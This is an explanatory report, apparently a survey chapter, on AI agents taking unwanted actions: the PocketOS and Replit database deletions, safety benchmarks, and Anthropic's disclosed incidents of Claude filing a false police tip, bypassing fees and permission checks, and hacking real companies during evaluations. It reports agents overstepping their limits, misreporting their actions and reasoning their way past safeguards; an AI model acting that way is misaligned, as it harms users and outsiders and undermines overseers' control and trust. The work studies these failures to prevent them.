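A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume, but PocketOS used this one to manage web domains for its services, which probably required access to production. The narrower project tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, and Crane complains that Railway's tokens do not restrict which operations they allow. If so, a token for the production environment alone would still have permitted the deletion. To prevent it, PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Security engineers call this least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its current task requires. Even then, an agent searching files might find a more powerful token elsewhere.

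Delaying the deletion would have helped more. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with a 48-hour delay PocketOS itself could probably have cancelled the deletion that afternoon. The delay would have worked whether the agent was careless, mistaken or malicious, as long as somebody noticed in time and the agent could not skip it. Railway introduced delayed deletion within days.

The delay has a minor drawback. Deleted volumes stay in the list for 48 hours, so a deletion can seem to have failed. That August, another customer, meirelon, kept repeating the command for this reason and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions were failing. Repeating the command did no harm, but an agent that misread the list in the same way might try something more drastic.

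Railway had separate backups, which saved the data but did not prevent the outage, because PocketOS could neither see them nor restore them without Railway's help. A daily copy held with another company would have let PocketOS start restoring on Friday and lose at most a day of bookings. That copy would also have needed protection from the agent, because a token for the second company in another readable file would have exposed it.

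Finally, the agent could have stopped and asked, but the developer might well have said yes. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked to delete a staging volume, the developer might have made the same assumption. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published the month before the incident, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, accept 93% of permission requests. Asking about the token would have been more useful, since a developer could easily see that a token for managing domains should not be needed to repair staging.

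Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model check risky actions before they run. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the automatic check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its testing. Asking is therefore better than guessing, but it protects less well than making deletions reversible.

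### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent quoted an instruction never to guess and said that it had guessed anyway. It wrote that it had not checked whether the staging and production environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as an on-the-record admission, and many news outlets put it in their headlines.

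A full log of the session would help check parts of the reply, such as whether the agent had opened the documentation or looked up the volume. But the log could not confirm what the agent had assumed or why it chose to delete. The model wrote its explanation afterwards, with the rules, the command and the user's question available, so it could have produced a convincing list of broken rules whatever had led to the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what will please the user, and someone who has just lost a database may well want an apology.

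The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's technical report on the model's behaviour, gives more direct evidence about this model. It describes a test in which a software tool returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. This looked like a lie, so researchers traced the internal computation behind the answer. They found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result overrode the tool's output. They saw no sign of intentional deception at that point. But after the model had written 491, its internal activity began to represent the answer as deceptive, which was a more damning interpretation than the actual cause supported. This is one example from arithmetic, and it concerns internal activity instead of a written confession, but it shows that a model can misjudge why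 it did something even when it has no obvious reason to make itself look bad.

The confession also overstates how clearly the rules applied. The one safety rule that it quotes in full forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a cloud volume. The agent argued afterwards that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule listed, which is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose. The instruction never to guess did cover the deletion, but only if the agent recognised at the time that it was guessing.

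Anthropic's automatic checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not such explanations. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about its actions or the user's messages, so that this text cannot lead the checker to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the checker did worse at spotting overreach. The same caution makes sense after an accident, because agents' apologies have become too common to be a good guide to any particular case. In September 2026, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised.

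### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. When questioned, the agent said that it had run commands without authorisation and had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It also falsely told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its restore system, and started work on a mode in which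 the agent could plan but not change anything.

The freeze makes this a clearer case of disobedience than PocketOS, where the user had not specifically forbidden the agent to touch cloud storage. The false statement about recovery also gives users a more practical reason to distrust an agent's explanations, because a user who believes it may give up on data that still exists. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent. At PocketOS, misleading information in Railway's documentation and website also made recoverable data look lost. Both companies responded mainly by changing what an agent could damage, without waiting to find out why it had disobeyed or guessed.

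### Broken rules or a fragile system

The PocketOS case can be read as the model breaking its rules. Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour. Its post on auto mode describes an agent that hit a login error and began systematically searching files for other tokens. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes an Anthropic risk report that found "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Opus 4.6 in internal use. The search for a token at PocketOS therefore looks like a known tendency of the model. Crane also lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

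On the other reading, the fault lay in a system that let one wrong guess destroy everything. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April supports this reading, because the same command proved dangerous even without an agent acting on its own initiative. But that customer had decided to delete a volume and had the authority to do so, which the PocketOS agent lacked. Better safeguards at Railway would have prevented lasting harm, but the agent would still have taken a key that nobody had given it for the job.

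The model's behaviour explains why the deletion happened, and the design of the system explains why it disrupted a small company and its customers for a weekend. The incident was probably not a system accident by Perrow's strict standard, since it involved avoidable mistakes that people already knew about, such as the unprotected command at Railway.

Anthropic's post on auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and two of them fit this case. One is overeagerness, where an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happens to find. The other is an honest mistake about how far the effects will reach, such as believing that a shared resource is only for testing. Nothing in the published accounts supports the remaining two, which are planted instructions from an attacker and a goal of the agent's own. Using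 the token was overeager, and if the agent's explanation is right, deleting the volume was also an honest mistake. The distinction matters for prevention because a model that knew more about Railway might have left the production database alone but could still have used the token to delete something else.

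## Tests of computer-use agents on ordinary requests

To find out whether incidents like the database deletion at PocketOS are rare, researchers have given agents harmless-sounding tasks on simulated computers and checked for damage. Much of this work uses computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen. The tests have shown that agents do tend to cause harm, but the headline percentages are easy to misread because researchers usually look for situations in which agents behave badly.

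### AutoElicit

Jones and colleagues built an automated search called AutoElicit. It looks for "unintended behaviour", which they define by four conditions:

- The agent does something the user did not want, on a reasonable reading of the instruction.
- The instruction and the contents of the computer are harmless, and nobody is trying to trick the agent.
- The action is unsafe, for example because it exposes private data, corrupts files or makes a system unavailable.
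- The agent took the harmful step deliberately, as far as its written reasoning shows, and did not just click the wrong button.

The remote-login case described earlier, in which the agent turned on password login for every account instead of changing just one, meets all four conditions. The fourth requires only that the agent meant to change the setting, not that it wanted to make the machine less secure.

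The search starts from OSWorld, a public collection of everyday computer tasks. A language model reads a description of a task's opening screen, proposes a plausible harm, and slightly changes the instruction to make that harm more likely, usually by leaving something vague or giving the agent more discretion. Three other models grade the results and discard the weak ones. This produced 361 starting points, or "seeds", from 66 tasks.

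The agent being tested then carries out the reworded task. One model summarises the agent's actions, using the screenshots as evidence, and another judges whether they caused harm. If they did not, a further model rewrites the instruction based on the failed attempts, for up to ten rounds. Before each new run, graders check that the instruction still sounds like something a person would ask, keeps the original goal, and does not request or strongly hint at the harm.

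In one successful case, a user wants to send a payment reminder to students who owe tuition. The reworded request also asks for any supporting finance documents, and the agent attaches a record of every student's payment status. In another, a user asks the agent to clean up untracked files in a software project before uploading it. The project has no saved history, so the version-control program counts every file as untracked, and the agent deletes them all.

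The table gives the share of seeds for which AutoElicit found a harmful run, with GPT-5 doing the rewriting:

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (120 seeds only) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

With Haiku, about one seed in ten led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical, meaning it was hard or impossible to reverse. Jones and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model used at PocketOS, on 60 seeds that had produced some of the worst harm with Haiku. The search succeeded on 80% of the operating-system seeds and 70% of the others.

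### Why these are not everyday rates

The 72.5% figure for Haiku is the share of tasks for which AutoElicit, trying up to ten wordings, found at least one that led to harm, so the rate of harm on a single run could be much lower. An agent with a 12% chance of doing harm on each run would do so at least once in ten runs about 72% of the time. AutoElicit also learns from its failures, so later wordings should be more likely to lead to harm than random ones. Depending on the agent and the set-up, 69% to 86% of the successes needed at least one rewrite after the first attempt.

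The automatic judge makes errors too. Three researchers reviewed 166 runs that it had marked as harmful, and at least two of them agreed with the judge in 79.5% of cases. For Haiku's runs the figure was 76.8%, which would lower Haiku's rates to roughly 56% and 47%. The reviewers often disagreed with one another about whether an action was harmful or whether the instruction had invited it. The judge was more reliable about serious harm than minor harm.

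The unaltered tasks give a better idea of normal behaviour. Jones and colleagues ran each one five times and excluded any that led to harm even once. This removed 8 of the 66 tasks for Haiku and 10 for Operator, so some harm occurred without any rewording. But these were tasks for which a model had already generated a plausible harm, and only the automatic judge checked the runs. Measuring the everyday rate of harm would require a random sample of real requests.

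Instructions that had caused harm once often did so again. When Jones and colleagues repeated 152 such instructions five times each with Haiku, 57.6% of the new runs were harmful. They also gave 117 instructions that had caused harm with Haiku or Opus 4.5 to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. Agents from different developers therefore share some of the same weaknesses. For example, vague requests to clean up often led agents to delete too much. Everyday instructions often leave out details, so some users will probably use such wordings by accident.

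### Blind goal-directedness

While AutoElicit varies the instruction, *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses 90 tasks written by hand, many of which become harmful only because of what is on the computer. It tests for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is safe, possible or sensible in context. For each of nine AI models, a language model judged whether the agent showed this tendency and whether it completed the undesired action.

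| Type of task | Example | Showed the tendency | Completed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context makes the task harmful | Sharing meeting notes that contain private remarks | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Running one of two tidying scripts without reading it, which deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| The goal is contradictory or impossible | "Protecting" confidential files by giving everyone access | 87.4% | 28.9% |
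| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The completion rate is lowest in the third group partly because nearly half of its tasks are impossible. Weak models also had low completion rates. Llama-3.2-11B, a small Meta model, showed the tendency in 88.8% of tasks but completed only 17.7% because it was not good enough at using a computer. A more capable model with the same tendency would do more damage.

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these are not everyday rates either. Some of the tasks also test something different from what AutoElicit tests. A user who asks an agent to give everyone access to confidential files has requested the harmful step, even if the stated purpose contradicts it. An agent that complies is too obedient, whereas the agent that changed everyone's login settings did more than the user asked.

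When Shayegani and colleagues added a warning to the agents' standing instructions, telling them to pause before each step and reflect on the context, the rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. The models could evidently detect many of these problems but did not check for them unprompted.

Agents sometimes noticed that a request was unsafe and still went ahead. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure and named a safer setting, then typed the insecure one anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that a 20,000-gigabyte partition was unsafe and unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, but decided to proceed because the user had asked for it. Both models put the literal request ahead of what the user would presumably have wanted, so trying hard to be helpful can itself contribute to harm.

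### Newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are now a year or more old, and newer ones do better. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 situations based on records of agents at work. It stopped each record at a risky moment and asked the model for its next thought and action. It also changed one detail at a time. In one record, a user wants a computer running video-editing software to shut down at midnight, and in the altered version the computer is running an intensive-care monitor.

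The leading models acted unsafely in only 5–7% of situations where there was a safe way to do what the user asked. This rose to 27–40% where there was no safe way and the model needed to warn, ask, refuse or suggest something else. General-purpose models that anyone can download acted unsafely in 58–83% of these situations. Today's best agents therefore seem fairly good at choosing a safe method, but much worse at recognising when they should not carry out a request as given.

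The models also adapted poorly when supervision was removed. Shang and colleagues changed some situations so that nobody could review an action before it took effect, and 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. An action that is reasonable when a person will review it first can be reckless when it takes effect immediately, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

Developers' own reports also show improvement. On Anthropic's test for destructive actions, the failure rate was 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online guide to the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. In a simulation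 of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That category is broader than destructive actions, and because the underlying rate is not stated, it is unclear how common the behaviour remains. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, describes Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In under 0.01%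 of cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. A rate that low is reassuring for a single user, but it could still produce many incidents across millions of tasks.

### The Hot Mess of AI

A failure rate does not show whether an agent makes the same error every time or a different one on each run. Hägele and colleagues address this in *The Hot Mess of AI* through their split between systematic error (bias) and erratic error (variance). Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

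error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent attempts a coding task ten times, scoring 1 each time its program passes a test and 0 each time it fails. Bias is the distance between the agent's average score and the target of 1, and variance is the spread of its scores around their average.

| Result of ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
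| Fails every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Fails five times | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Fails once | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The agent that fails once has the highest error-incoherence, although it is by far the most reliable. With a single pass-or-fail test, the share of error due to variance always equals the pass rate. The measure therefore describes the kind of error that remains, not the amount.

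Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more erratic when models reasoned longer, but this might only mean that hard questions produce more guessing. To check, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, having sampled at least 30 answers to most questions. Accuracy was similar, but variance made up considerably more of the error in the longer attempts. The same was true of coding tasks when the agent took more actions. One likely reason is that small deviations add up over a long sequence unless something corrects them.

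The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their errors became more consistent, but on the hardest questions the share of errors that were erratic stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

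From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics dispute this inference. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between its technical meaning of "incoherence" and the everyday one. The table supports this objection, since few people would call an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten a hot mess. RobertM adds that the experiments could not justify conclusions about future alignment, whichever way they came out. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested. The essay *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but says that "incoherence" covers at least three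 problems with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which matters more for incidental harm. Their tasks have clear targets, such as a correct answer or a set of tests to pass. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error would become dominant as models improve. Everyday requests rarely have such clear targets, so an agent may consistently follow the literal wording but miss what the user wanted.

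### Deliberate actions and erratic results

AutoElicit (Jones and colleagues) counts only deliberate actions, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues) predicts mostly erratic failures. The two are compatible because AutoElicit looks for a plan within one run and *The Hot Mess of AI* compares the results of many runs. An agent could reason carefully and delete a folder in one run, then decide to leave it alone when given the same instruction in another.

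The repeated AutoElicit runs fit this description. Haiku caused harm in only 57.6% of them, although the instructions had not changed. If each run counts as a pass-or-fail test, variance accounts for at most 42% of the error, so most of it was systematic. But Jones and colleagues had selected these instructions because they had already caused harm, which favours instructions that fail consistently. AutoElicit also cannot show what proportion of all harm is deliberate, because it excludes slips by definition.

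Inconsistency makes testing harder for anyone deploying an agent. At Haiku's average rate, a single trial of one of these harmful instructions would look safe about 42% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to the same question reduces variance, but they note that this is impractical for actions in the world because they often cannot be undone.

Deliberate actions may also become harder to tell from slips. Operator provides no written reasoning, so Jones and colleagues could judge it only by its actions and screenshots. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If an investigator found no harmful plan in such a model's reasoning, they would have weaker grounds for calling the damage an accident.

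## Claude's false police tip and other actions on live websites

The tests in the previous section ran on simulated computers or recorded situations, so a bad action could not hurt anyone outside them, but a test on the live web can harm real people. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases in which Claude models took unwanted actions on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police in Philadelphia a made-up tip about a murder.

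### The homicide tip

Anthropic had assigned Haiku to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". The instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

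One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about unsolved killings. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Haiku submitted the tip form for a real case. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, notes that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Haiku asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty.

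The tip entered the department's records, and the email announcing it went to a spam folder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that no one read the tip and that it never reached the centre that vets tips for investigators. Police officials did not explain why the email had gone to spam, so it is unclear whether another false tip would also go unread.

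### The delay

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, while reviewing old test transcripts. The police say the company told them on 7 October, but Anthropic's report gives 8 October, the day the two sides met and officers located the tip. By the police's account, the department had gone 81 days without knowing that one of its murder cases contained invented evidence. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families as well as investigators.

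Most of the delay was in detecting the tip. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, five days after the tip, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left tests that looked less risky, including this one, for last. That order was reasonable given what the cybersecurity tests had turned up. But a model that fills in forms on random pages can contact any public body that has an online form, however harmless the task sounds.

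Anthropic's automatic checks were also designed to detect a different problem. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one check that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Another searched transcripts of tests on unreleased models for similar escapes. Haiku 4.5 had already been released, and its test involved the internet by design, so there was no escape to detect.

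The last nine days are harder to justify. Anthropic says it informed the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police say Anthropic had shut down the test on the day it found the tip. A short warning that day would have let the department remove the tip while the review continued.

The delay was part of the harm because nobody can withdraw a false tip until someone knows it is false. The founder of PocketOS noticed the missing database within minutes, but a false tip looks like any other tip. Only Anthropic had the records showing where this one came from. If detectives had acted on it, they might have wasted weeks or suspected an innocent person, and a correction in October would not have undone that.

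Slow detection also lets an error recur. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public form in May, and another 19 in August. The department processed none of them. If Anthropic had noticed the first application, it could probably have prevented the other 19.

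### Four kinds of behaviour

Anthropic sorts the incidents into four categories. The examples below come from its report, as Bot Mutiny and Novaknown describe it.

| Behaviour | Example | Who else it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server | Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it used a flaw in the university's server | The university |
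| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the homicide tip | The police and, potentially, the victim's family |
| Getting at data that required a token or a fee | Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying | The agency |
| Using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool | Claude models bypassed restrictions on the tool they use to fetch web pages | The companies or volunteers running those services |

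Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is sensible, but it makes Anthropic's account harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In the unpaid database query, for example, an Anthropic researcher was working on a statistics project, and the data cost money. Mythos 5 could have reported the price and asked whether to pay it. Instead it queried the database with an access token taken from the agency's public dashboard. The fee was the agency's condition for providing the data, but the model treated it as a technical fault to get past. The agent at PocketOS had treated a failed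 login in much the same way.

The visa applications may fit this pattern too. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. If so, the agents should have reported that the exercise was broken.

The homicide tip fits less well, since nothing was in Haiku's way. It looks more like underspecification. Whoever wrote the instructions had thought of purchases and new accounts but apparently not of false testimony. A false police report might count as "destructive", but the word more naturally suggests deleting or damaging something.

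A third cause appeared in a related test, in which Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Clearer instructions might have prevented the homicide tip but not these submissions, because the instruction was already clear and Claude was wrong about how the website worked. A program that blocked every submission would have prevented the harm in both cases.

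### People who never chose to use the agent

PocketOS had chosen to use an AI agent and could have limited the agent's access. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, did not know that the test existed, had given Haiku no instructions, and could not tell it to stop. They had only their own defences, and stronger ones would have drawbacks. For example, if the department rejected anonymous tips, it would lose witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

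An intent-aligned agent protects such people only as far as its operator wants it to. In Philadelphia the operator was Anthropic, and Claude submitted the false tip even though Anthropic certainly did not want to mislead a murder investigation.

Loyalty to the user can also harm outsiders. The unpaid query helped the researcher's project at the agency's expense. An agent that cared only about its user's wishes would have had a reason to stop only if it thought the researcher would object. Most researchers probably would, so a well-intentioned agent offers outsiders some indirect protection. That protection is weaker when the user does not care, and absent when the user is happy to avoid the fee. The law may require care towards outsiders whatever the user wants.

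### What Haiku could have known

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content", and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic adds that its view may change with further analysis. The explanation is plausible because the task called for examples, and asking for a reply without giving contact details would be an odd way to deceive someone. The missing details are weak evidence, though, because Haiku's instructions forbade it to enter personal data.

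Even if Haiku meant the text as an example, it had good reason to think that the form was real. It was working on live web pages, and this one named a street and asked for information about a killing. Haiku could not be certain, since a practice copy of the site might look identical, but it did not need certainty to hold back. Leaving a fake form unsent would lose one example, whereas sending a real one would put false evidence into a murder case. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" when Claude suspects a test.

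The tip is hard to call a mistake under the broad definition of "know" in Google DeepMind's safety plan, because a language model can surely predict that a police tip form sends tips to the police. Haiku may have failed to use that knowledge rather than lacked it.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that telling agents whether they are in a test would not be enough to fix this. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. If Claude models are similar, Haiku's belief that its job was to produce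 examples may have mattered more than whether it thought the page was real, though this is a guess because the study did not cover this case. The study also suggests that tests can exaggerate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but misbehavior in a test can still affect people outside it, as when the police department received the false tip.

Newer Claude models appear to act more often on a belief that they are being tested. cheema reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the belief made the model more or less careful. An agent that becomes less careful when it suspects a test would be dangerous on any real website that it mistakes for a test.

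### Was the impact minimal?

Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far "had minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the intrusions into real organisations' systems that it had reported in July and September. The known outcomes support this. No detective followed up the tip, no official processed the visa applications, and to Anthropic's knowledge no customer data was involved.

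Novaknown replies that the impact was small because a spam filter in Philadelphia held, and that nothing on Anthropic's side caught the tip. The first claim slightly overstates the filter's role, because the department also has people who vet tips and credited them with limiting the damage. The second claim is correct and more important. We can infer little from the "minimal impact" of these cases about the risk of letting a model submit forms to strangers, because the next recipient may have weaker defences. Venkat Margapuri of Villanova University, who had no part in the tests, called unauthorised form submission "a high-risk action".

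The US government took a harsher view. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Unauthorized" seems fair, but "fraudulent" normally implies an intention to deceive, which the published evidence does not establish. The task force also called disclosure "not optional" and warned companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Curi and colleagues point out that it did not explain in its statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

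Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found it encouraging that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but said the incidents showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic ran the tests, searched the transcripts and assessed the damage, and the police could not have found the source of the tip on their own.

### Cutting off the live internet

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Anthropic tested new filtering software on the cases in the report, and it blocked all of them. This is a good start, but new incidents will be a harder test because the software was designed in response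 to these.

The company also plans to train Claude to be less persistent. But although it puts a lot of effort into giving its models good values, it acknowledged that alignment training alone is not sufficient, at least in the short term.

The suspension protects outsiders from Anthropic's tests, but customers still use Claude on the live web, where it routinely encounters forms, fees and broken pages. Offline tests may also miss problems that appear only on real sites. On 5 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported no further similar incidents. It said Anthropic had narrowed live access and switched off some web capabilities. That sounds weaker than the complete suspension announced in October, but the article did not report that Anthropic had lifted it.

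## Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

The false police tip turned out to be nearly harmless, but in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In July Anthropic mostly blamed a faulty test set-up that had misled the models about where they were. By September it was calling the models' behaviour reckless. Both times it said it had found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which raises doubts about how reassuring that finding should be.

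### The set-up

One way Anthropic measures how well its models can hack is through "capture-the-flag" exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises discussed here. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and ran them without the filters that normally block hacking. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

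In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed three incidents found by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

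| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Got into an outsider's computer after accidentally cutting itself off from its practice target | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, and copied and deleted user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
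| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its practice target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognised the company as real |

The Mythos 5 incident could have done much more damage. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security firms, which install new packages to check them. The registry removed this package within an hour.

### From operational failure to recklessness

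In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Models in a capture-the-flag exercise are instructed to attack something, and these models were following that instruction while believing, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. On this account, they were well-intentioned agents with a false belief. That would count as a mistake under Google DeepMind's safety plan, and the natural remedy would be a better test environment.

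Some facts in the July account already fitted this badly. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it kept attacking. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. An early response on LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, objected to defending Claude on the basis of what it believed. The essay called for better thinking about what models believe when they engage in motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it is convenient.

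By 31 August Anthropic was describing motivated reasoning and recklessness as alignment failures, while still partly blaming the faulty set-up. In its full assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic defined biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's actions, and recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. It also said that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, since they relied on what Claude said it believed.

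### Editing the evidence and running the model again

In the most useful experiments, researchers cut off the record of an original run at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let the model continue many times while another AI model imitated the outside systems. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its target was simulated, signs that the target was real should have made it attack less often.

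In re-runs, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of the re-runs with this evidence, about the same as before. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

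When a line in the latest output stated that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. So the model stopped when it was told for certain that the target was real, but a good chance that it was real was not enough.

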